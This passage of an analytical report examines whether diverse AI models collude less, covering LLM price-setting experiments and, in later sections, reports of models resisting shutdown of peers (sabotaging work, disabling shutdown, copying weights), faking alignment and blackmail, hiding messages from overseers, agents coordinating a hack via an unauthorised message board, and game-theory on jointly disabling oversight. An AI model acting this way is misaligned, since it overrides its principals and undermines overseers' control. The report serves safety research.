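Lee's September 2026 experiment fills this gap. It used four cheap models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each market had four sellers, which all ran on the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each ran on a different one. Each of the 11 combinations had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The agents saw everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds but could not communicate.

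In single-model markets, the average price over the last 50 rounds was $2.29 for Gemini, $1.91 for Claude, $1.51 for DeepSeek and $2.62 for GPT-5 Nano. The GPT agents charged so much that buyers left and profits fell below the competitive level, so they weren't colluding successfully. The profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Lee warns against using profit alone to measure collusion, because the index drops when prices are too high as well as when they are too low.

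Lee calculates mixing effects in profit and finds that they go both ways. The published prices allow the same calculation from the buyers' side.

| Sellers | Price | Average of single-model prices | M in price | M in profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | $2.08 | $2.10 | −$0.02 | +0.16 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | $1.82 | $1.90 | −$0.08 | +0.25 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | $1.56 | $1.71 | −$0.15 | −0.19 |
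| Gemini and GPT | $2.06 | $2.46 | −$0.40 | +0.06 |
| Claude and GPT | $1.55 | $2.27 | −$0.72 | −0.36 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | $1.55 | $2.07 | −$0.52 | −0.15 |
| All four | $1.41 | $2.08 | −$0.67 | −0.38 |

Prices in every mixed market were lower than the average across the corresponding single-model markets, even where sellers' profits rose. Sellers and buyers can both gain because sellers in some single-model markets charged more than the monopoly price. For example, four of the 20 all-Gemini runs ended with prices far above that level. Adding Claude sellers made such overpricing rarer, which helped both groups.

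Most of the benefit to buyers depends on GPT-5 Nano, whose prices drifted upwards when all the other sellers were copies of it. In the three pairs without it, mixing lowered the average price by 2 to 15 cents. Lee also measures how well buyers do, on a scale from 0 at the monopoly price to 1 at the competitive price. On this scale, M was −0.02 for Gemini and Claude, +0.04 for Gemini and DeepSeek, and +0.20 for Claude and DeepSeek, the only noticeable gain of the three.

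The four-model market scored 0.94 for buyers, compared with an average of 0.17 for the four single-model markets. This is the best evidence so far that diversity protects buyers. But the four-model market differs from the two-model ones both in having more kinds of model and in combining GPT-5 Nano with several partners. A market with only Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek would show whether three models that normally settle on a price still do so together, but Lee didn't run one. Also, none of the seven effects on profit in Lee's main test is significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, although the four-model effect is significant in a second test.

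Mixing models didn't by itself stop prices from settling. Without GPT-5 Nano, prices settled in 50 of 60 mixed runs and 52 of 60 single-model runs. With GPT-5 Nano, they settled in only 11 of 100 runs. Its agents moved their prices a little towards their rivals' every round, and the rivals responded, so prices kept changing.

Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude always at $2.50. Both cut their prices during the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped reacting, while DeepSeek was quicker to undercut and kept adjusting for longer. Markets with Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a higher price than markets without them.

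### Who profits from a high price

The sellers that kept prices up earned less than those that undercut them slightly. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged $1.79. DeepSeek earned more in 14 of the 20 runs, and Gemini earned more in one. After round 30, Gemini cut its price in response to only 22 per cent of new undercuts, so the gap persisted. DeepSeek also earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT-5 Nano.

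Selection could therefore break up a cartel. If sellers copy the most profitable model around them, they will switch from Gemini to DeepSeek, and sellers in an all-DeepSeek market charge $1.51 instead of $1.82. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each seller would gain by switching but the group would end up poorer, though here buyers would benefit. Lee didn't test markets with three sellers on one of these models and one on the other, so it is unknown whether each switch along the way would raise the seller's profit.

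Lee points out that the same result complicates enforcing the law, because the company that raised the price gained least from it. A regulator looking for the biggest winner would instead find a follower that never led a price rise.

### Sellers that can talk to one another

Explicit agreements might overcome differences that prevent silent coordination. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers message each other in a market with five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents. Each lot of metal costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every agent can offer to trade one lot. The program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and sets each price halfway between the two. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or on a mixture of three GPT and two Claude agents, though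 newer models have since replaced both.

Agrawal and colleagues measured asking prices and how closely they agreed, as well as trade prices and profits. They also had GPT-4.1-mini rate each seller's private reasoning from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination). They treat $90, the midpoint between $80 and $100, as the competitive price. That benchmark is questionable because, with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, supply equals demand at any price in that range. A price above $90 could therefore come from tough bargaining without collusion.

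| Sellers | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
| 3 GPT-4.1, 2 Claude | $89.37 | $638 |
| 5 Claude | $88.63 | $536 |

The weighted average of the single-model prices is $90.32, so M is about −$0.95 for price. M for profit is about +$62. The mixed sellers traded at slightly lower prices but seem to have completed more trades. Both values of M are well within the margins of error. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that mixed groups are not always less prone to collusion, and their data can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

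Communication and pressure, which were tested with all the sellers running on GPT-4.1, had clearer effects. Messages between sellers raised the average trade price from $87.71 to $90.52, though the sellers' total profit fell because they held out for high prices and missed trades. When a monitoring agent read the messages and could limit them to five characters, the price fell to $86.24. Some sellers then tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to shut down agents with low margins, the price rose to about $96, with or without monitoring.

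Newer models from different developers also readily agree on prices, but they don't always keep to the agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), the models were paying $1.50 for each drink, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

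Models from the same developer differ in how willing they are to start a cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in a contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' earlier post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. These contests show that different models can agree to collude, but without matching contests between copies of one model, they can't show whether mixing models made such agreements rarer or easier to break.

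### Should regulators require different models?

Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers encourage competing companies to use different kinds of algorithm. Their Q-learning result supports this, but requiring models from different developers would be much less reliable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of companies that choose how much of each product to make and can collude by dividing the products between them. Lee reports that pairs of different models, drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

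The effect of a diversity rule also depends on which model sellers used before. In Lee's market, switching half of the sellers in an all-Gemini market to DeepSeek would cut the average price from $2.29 to $1.82. Switching half of the sellers in an all-DeepSeek market to Gemini would raise it from $1.51 to $1.82. A regulator would need to know how the specific models behave together, and Lee expects the ranking to change as developers release new ones.

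Some of the protection against collusion might not last without a rule. GPT-5 Nano kept prices from settling, but it earned less than every model it competed against, so companies would have a reason to drop it. Sellers might also look for models that work well together. When mixed, Gemini and Claude earned profits 92 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, more than either did with its own copies.

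The differences that matter most are in agents' goals, what they can see and how they react to a price cut. Regulators can influence some of these with older methods. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing future price rises, and how the entry of a fourth mobile operator in France broke up coordination among the existing three. Hiding current prices from rival agents would be harder, because online shoppers need to see them and the agents can usually read the same pages.

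In experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, direct enforcement worked better than a written ban. A system that monitored the market and imposed penalties reduced severe collusion from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent, across same-model and mixed pairs. Telling the agents in their prompts not to collude did not reliably reduce collusion. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, however, a similar instruction led patient GPT-5-mini sellers to cut their prices almost to cost. But companies that profit from high prices have little reason to add such an instruction, and a regulator would struggle to check that they had.

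## What the games can say about collusion and conflict among AI systems

Colluding sellers cost buyers money. People who worry about AI risk have worse outcomes in mind, such as AI systems that help one another escape human control, or that fight one another and harm bystanders. According to the tradeoff described at the beginning of this report, diverse systems are less likely to do the first and more likely to do the second. Reaching that conclusion from the games takes four steps:

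1. Mixing different models lowers cooperation in games.
2. Collusion against people draws on the same capacity to cooperate, so mixed groups will collude less.
3. Agents that don't cooperate end up in damaging conflict, so mixed groups will fight more.
4. Choosing diverse systems therefore trades one risk for the other.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Steps 2 and 3 treat cooperation as a single quantity. Hammond and colleagues instead divide failures among AI agents into three kinds, depending on the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

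| Failure | What the agents want | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same thing | They fail to achieve it together |
| Conflict | Different things | They miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none |
| Collusion | Enough in common to work together | They cooperate where people need them not to |

The proposed tradeoff leaves out miscoordination, which mixing models can cause. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Neither driver gained anything by blocking the road. Hammond and colleagues didn't test pairs trained on the same country's rules, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect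 of mixing, but such pairs would presumably have done much better.

### From prompted players to systems with their own aims

The first step holds in only some games. Mixing models lowered cooperation when a reciprocating model met a defector, or when a group had nothing to spare for a weak member. Mixing makes no difference in one-shot games between agents that know nothing about each other, and with newer models, a good mediator seems to prevent the loss of cooperation.

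Even a clear result in a game may not carry over to advanced systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that agents may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that an agent that pursues its goal weakly can appear cooperative. Simple games leave out much of what matters in real disputes, while complicated ones make it hard to tell a cooperative agent from a clever one. In the earlier experiments, some models contributed even when doing so helped nobody, which may reflect weak reasoning rather than goodwill. A more capable successor might stop contributing without being any more hostile.

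The players' goals also come from their prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped contributing at zero risk once Huynh and colleagues told it that only its own payoff mattered. The experiment shows how the model follows an instruction, and it would have played differently under another one. A system with its own aims would keep them when the prompt changed. Cooperation between two such systems would depend on those aims, which could clash between copies of the same model or coincide between models from rival developers.

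### Refusing a favour and joining a plot

Selfish systems that refuse to help each other can still have reason to collude against human oversight. Suppose two such systems each refuse to give up 1 point so that the other can gain 2. Suppose also that each would gain 10 points if oversight failed, that disabling it takes both of them, and that each must give up 1 point to try. If both try, each ends up 9 points ahead, and if only one tries, it loses 1 point. A system that expects its partner to join with probability p gains 10p − 1 points on average by trying, so a selfish system should try whenever p is above one in ten.

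This second game is a stag hunt. When told nothing about similarity, the models that Kundu and colleagues tested mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma but chose the stag in the stag hunt. A low cooperation rate in a social dilemma is therefore weak evidence that a model won't collude, because collusion may not require any sacrifice.

Mixing could still hinder collusion in other ways. The models chose the stag less often when told that their partner was very different, so distrust might keep some plots from starting. Agents that can't talk also need to arrive at the same plan independently. In the matching task of Ballestero and colleagues, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time, while different models did so 52 per cent of the time.

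How much this difference matters depends on how many agents have to match. *More than Independent* (2026) studies groups of up to 128 agents, including mixed-model groups, in a collusion game where one match is enough. The table applies the two matching rates to five pairs of agents and assumes that each pair succeeds or fails independently.

| What the plot requires | Chance with copies | Chance with different models |
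|---|---|---|
| At least one of five pairs matches | 99.8% | 97% |
| All five pairs match | 19% | 4% |

Diversity offers almost no protection when one success is enough, but it offers a lot when all the agents have to find the same plan. Pairs of copies probably also succeed and fail together more often than the calculation assumes, which would raise their chance in the second row and widen the gap there.

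Agents that can talk may need to hide their messages from an overseer. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. The two communicating models succeeded more often when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Copies share more of this knowledge than different models do, but an overseer running on the same model shares most of it too. Such an overseer may be better at spotting a hidden message, but also more likely to go along with it. Changing only the overseer's model could therefore improve or weaken oversight.

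### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested whether models would protect another AI agent from shutdown when nobody had asked them to. The eight models, which included GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, knew only how the other agent had behaved towards them. All eight sometimes protected it by putting errors in their work, disabling shutdown processes, pretending to comply or copying the agent's weights to another server. They did this more for cooperative agents but also for uncooperative ones, and the highest rate was 99 per cent.

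Two of these models, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, had defected almost every time in CoopEval when the games had no extra rules. They had been instructed to maximise their own points, which may explain much of the contrast. Still, a model that defects against an unfamiliar player in a game can break its instructions to help a model it works with.

Other researchers repeated the main experiments with five of the eight models. The models again protected other agents, especially cooperative ones, although the rates sometimes differed a lot from the original results. When the researchers replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review, the four models tested protected the employee about as much as the AI agent. This suggests something more like reluctance to harm a colleague than a special loyalty among AI systems. Some models, Claude in particular, refused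 the task openly, which is much less worrying than secretly changing the result.

These findings do not show whether models protect agents built by other developers as readily as they protect their own copies. It seems likely, because models that protect people, as in the human comparison, would probably also protect models from other families. A direct test would keep the history of cooperation the same and change only which developer is said to have built the other agent. If models protected that agent at the same rate, replacing copies with different models would do little to prevent this behaviour.

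Systems can also share an interest without caring about each other. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes three stages, in which models first fake agreement with their training to avoid having their preferences changed, then turn to blackmail or espionage when threatened with replacement, and finally protect other models. All models that resist their own replacement gain from anything that weakens oversight, even if they don't protect each other.

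### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents have colluded outside experiments on collusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test. One agent created a board where about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. That agent later handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which assigned jobs to the others. About 700 agents eventually joined an attack. CyberScoop reports that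 the agents planted code in a dataset, gained control of a machine that processed it and stole cloud credentials.

The incident shows that agents can organise themselves against people's wishes on a large scale, but it can't show what effect mixing models has. OpenAI told CyberScoop that two of its models carried out the attack, and that one of them, an internal model, did most of it. The group was therefore a mixed-model population by this report's definition, but both models came from one developer, and there was no matching single-model group for comparison.

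The agents also faced no obvious social dilemma. They had all received the same kind of task, so sharing a discovery could help one agent without hurting another much. The plot also didn't require every agent to take part, since only a small fraction of them used the board. A population with more kinds of model might have included one that reported the board to OpenAI, or one that joined just as readily.

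### Failing to cooperate is not yet fighting

An agent that gives nothing in the donor game leaves its partner no poorer than before. An agent that takes too many fish harms others, but it gains fish by doing so. In most of these games, players can't give up their own resources to harm another player, so the games can't show whether agents would.

The donor game with punishment is an exception, because the least generous model was not the one that suffered most from fighting. The option to punish barely changed the scores of GPT-4o, the least generous of the three models, but greatly lowered those of the more generous Gemini 1.5 Flash. These were single-model groups, though, and all three models are old.

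Step 3 must also explain why agents would fight when fighting harms them. Hammond and colleagues name two widely recognised causes, uncertainty about the other side and an inability to make believable promises. Suppose two systems dispute a resource worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each loses 20 points by fighting, whether or not it wins. Each can expect 30 points from a fight, so both would prefer any split that gives each between 30 and 70. If each instead believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 points from a fight, and no split of the 100 points can give both that much.

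Different models might disagree about the odds of winning more often than copies of one model do, so diversity could plausibly lead to conflict. But copies on opposite sides can make the same mistake, with each overestimating its own side. In a military simulation that Hammond and colleagues describe, copies of a single model controlled all eight countries in each run. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions.

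The best evidence for step 3 is the earlier game of chicken, in which Gemma 4 31B stopped giving way to a driver described as completely different. Dissimilarity could lead to a crash in that game, but only if the agents know they are dissimilar.

### Will advanced systems be alike?

The choice between copies and diverse systems may not arise if economics makes most systems alike, a possibility alignment researchers have debated since 2020. Because training a leading model costs far more than running it, the argument goes, its owner can run many copies, and most other companies will find it cheaper to pay for access than to train a rival. Those that do train a rival will tend to follow a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. If developers then use the first advanced system to build the next, the new system may inherit its alignment or misalignment.

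If this is right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist side by side. AI systems will coordinate easily, which makes catastrophes from failed bargaining between them less likely. But misaligned systems could wait and turn against people all at once, with no earlier failed attempt by one of them to warn people. Almost everything would then depend on whether developers had aligned the first advanced system.

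The strongest objection is that similar methods don't guarantee similar aims. Defenders reply that extra training for a particular job only teaches a general system which task to do and doesn't change its underlying aims. The games give the objection some support. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of one model on different invented documents, and the copies behaved very differently in the lake game. Cooperation rates also vary widely among models from a single developer. These differences in behaviour may or may not reflect lasting aims, but they show that a common origin doesn't guarantee a common disposition.

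Another objection is that humans are built very much alike and still fight wars. Even identical systems can have opposed aims if their goals are indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them. "Make my user richer" is a different goal for each copy when the copies serve rival users. Defenders accept this but expect bargaining between aligned systems to be much less dangerous than bargaining with a misaligned one. That may be true, but the defense again relies on the claim that aligned and misaligned systems won't coexist.

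### Do copies have a reason to betray each other?

Some safety plans have one AI system check another's work. If both are copies of a misaligned model, the checker may have no reason to expose the other. They have the same goals, and a checker that treats its choice as evidence of what its copies will do can reason that if it exposes another copy, the rest will do the same.

This argument works only if the copies share a goal that doesn't depend on which copy achieves it, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a copy's goals might be indexical, meaning that they refer to that particular copy. The paper also interprets some results of Palisade Research's shutdown experiments to mean that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. So whether copies share such a goal is unsettled even for current models.

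The argument also holds only if the copies accept that their choices are linked. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, at least with the original prompt, and defected against partners described as 100 per cent similar. A copy asked to check code also faces a different decision from the copy asked to write it, so the checker can't assume that their choices will match.

These replies show that copies may betray each other, but not that a developer can rely on them to do so. It would be safer to treat approval from five copies as little more than one approval. Copies can also make the same mistake, so this precaution makes sense even if none of them is colluding.

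### The case for diverse or competing systems

Supporters of diversity answer that designers can make collusion difficult by giving a group's members different training, knowledge and roles, rewarding some for finding faults in others' work, and limiting communication. One version of this idea is the King's College London proposal, described at the beginning of this report, in which agents with partly different values curb each other's extremes.

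A simple calculation shows both its appeal and its drawback. Suppose that all agents of one kind act alike, and that each kind has a 30 per cent chance of being willing to report a plot and a 5 per cent chance of being willing to attack other agents. If the kinds are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Kinds of model | Chance that no kind would report a plot | Chance that at least one kind would attack |
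|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 49% | 10% |
| 4 | 24% | 19% |
| 8 | 6% | 34% |

This is a better argument for the tradeoff than the one from the games, because it doesn't assume that mixed groups cooperate less. Diversity makes the group more likely to include both an informer and an attacker. The average share of agents willing to attack stays at 5 per cent however many kinds of model there are. But when a group with one kind of model has any agents willing to attack, all of them are, while in a group with eight kinds it is usually an eighth of them, and the rest may be able to contain the damage. The argument generously assumes that different models' dispositions are independent, even though developers train their models on similar text with similar methods.

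*Emergent Alignment via Competition* models a user who consults several AI systems, each of which tries to steer her towards its own goals. The paper proves that competition between them can serve her nearly as well as a perfectly aligned system would, provided that her goals are close to some weighted average of theirs. For example, suppose she cares equally about cost and safety. One system gives cost 80 per cent of its priority and safety the rest, while another gives cost 30 per cent. An average that weights the first system at 0.4 and the second at 0.6 matches her even balance exactly.

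More variety makes this condition easier to meet, and in the paper's polling data, a mixture of models' opinions matched human opinions better than any single model's did. But if every system puts some weight on a goal the user doesn't share, such as escaping human control, every weighted average of the systems will still include that goal. Competition would then help with most decisions but fail on those about human control, which worry safety researchers most. In the paper's simulations, competition reliably helped when the condition held, but did not always help when it failed.

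Sceptics doubt that any such design would stop systems much more intelligent than its designers from colluding. If twenty systems would all gain by cooperating, they may find a way nobody anticipated. Supporters reply that this possibility doesn't prove that every design will fail, and that designers control which channels, information and computing resources the systems have. Both points seem right. Diversity can make collusion harder for systems of limited ability, but it would be risky to rely on it alone for systems that can outthink the people who set the rules.

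The fourth step does not hold in general because the two risks have different causes. Conflict depends largely on whether the systems or their users want incompatible things, while collusion depends on whether the systems would gain together at people's expense. Several different systems could work together to escape control and then fight over what they had won, in which case diversity would have prevented neither collusion nor conflict. Enforceable agreements between users' agents, together with independent monitoring, might reduce both risks.

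### An experiment that would test the tradeoff

A direct test would let the same agents attack each other or collude against the person they work for. Suppose two agents each keep the accounts of one department in a company with a human owner. In each round, an agent either reports honestly or pads its figures. Padding works only if both agents do it, in which case the owner loses 6 points. If only one agent pads, the honest agent earns r points for exposing the padding. The table shows what the agent in each row earns.

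| | Partner reports honestly | Partner pads |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 2 | 2 + r |
| Pad | 0 | 4 |

With r at 0, the game is a stag hunt, and padding is the better choice if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to pad too. With r at 3, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which the cooperative choice harms the owner. Comparing the two would show whether mixing models disrupts collusion only when collusion requires restraint. After each round, an agent could spend 1 point to destroy 2 of its partner's. In half of the runs, the agent that finished with more points would win a large prize, which would give the two agents opposed aims.

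Each version needs three groups of pairs: two agents on model A, two on model B, and one agent on each model. The models should be about equally good at the accounts when working alone, so that incompetence isn't mistaken for honesty or aggression. Some agents should know which model their partner runs on and others should not, and some pairs should be able to exchange private messages. The task should look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

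If the tradeoff holds, mixing models should reduce joint padding and increase attacks. If mixing reduced padding and left attacks unchanged, diversity would protect the owner without adding conflict. If the prize increased attacks equally in all three groups, opposed aims would be the cause of the fighting, regardless of which models the agents ran on. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with copies trained towards different aims, as Kumar and colleagues did, to see whether the results depend on the goals being set by a prompt.

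The collusion half of the experiment would need fairly few runs. If pairs on model A padded together in 50 per cent of runs, pairs on model B in 30 per cent and mixed pairs in 20 per cent, about 55 runs per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Attacks may be much rarer. Detecting a rise from 1 per cent of runs in both single-model groups to 3 per cent in the mixed group would take about 670 runs per group. A small experiment could therefore easily show that diversity reduces collusion but miss the conflict it causes.
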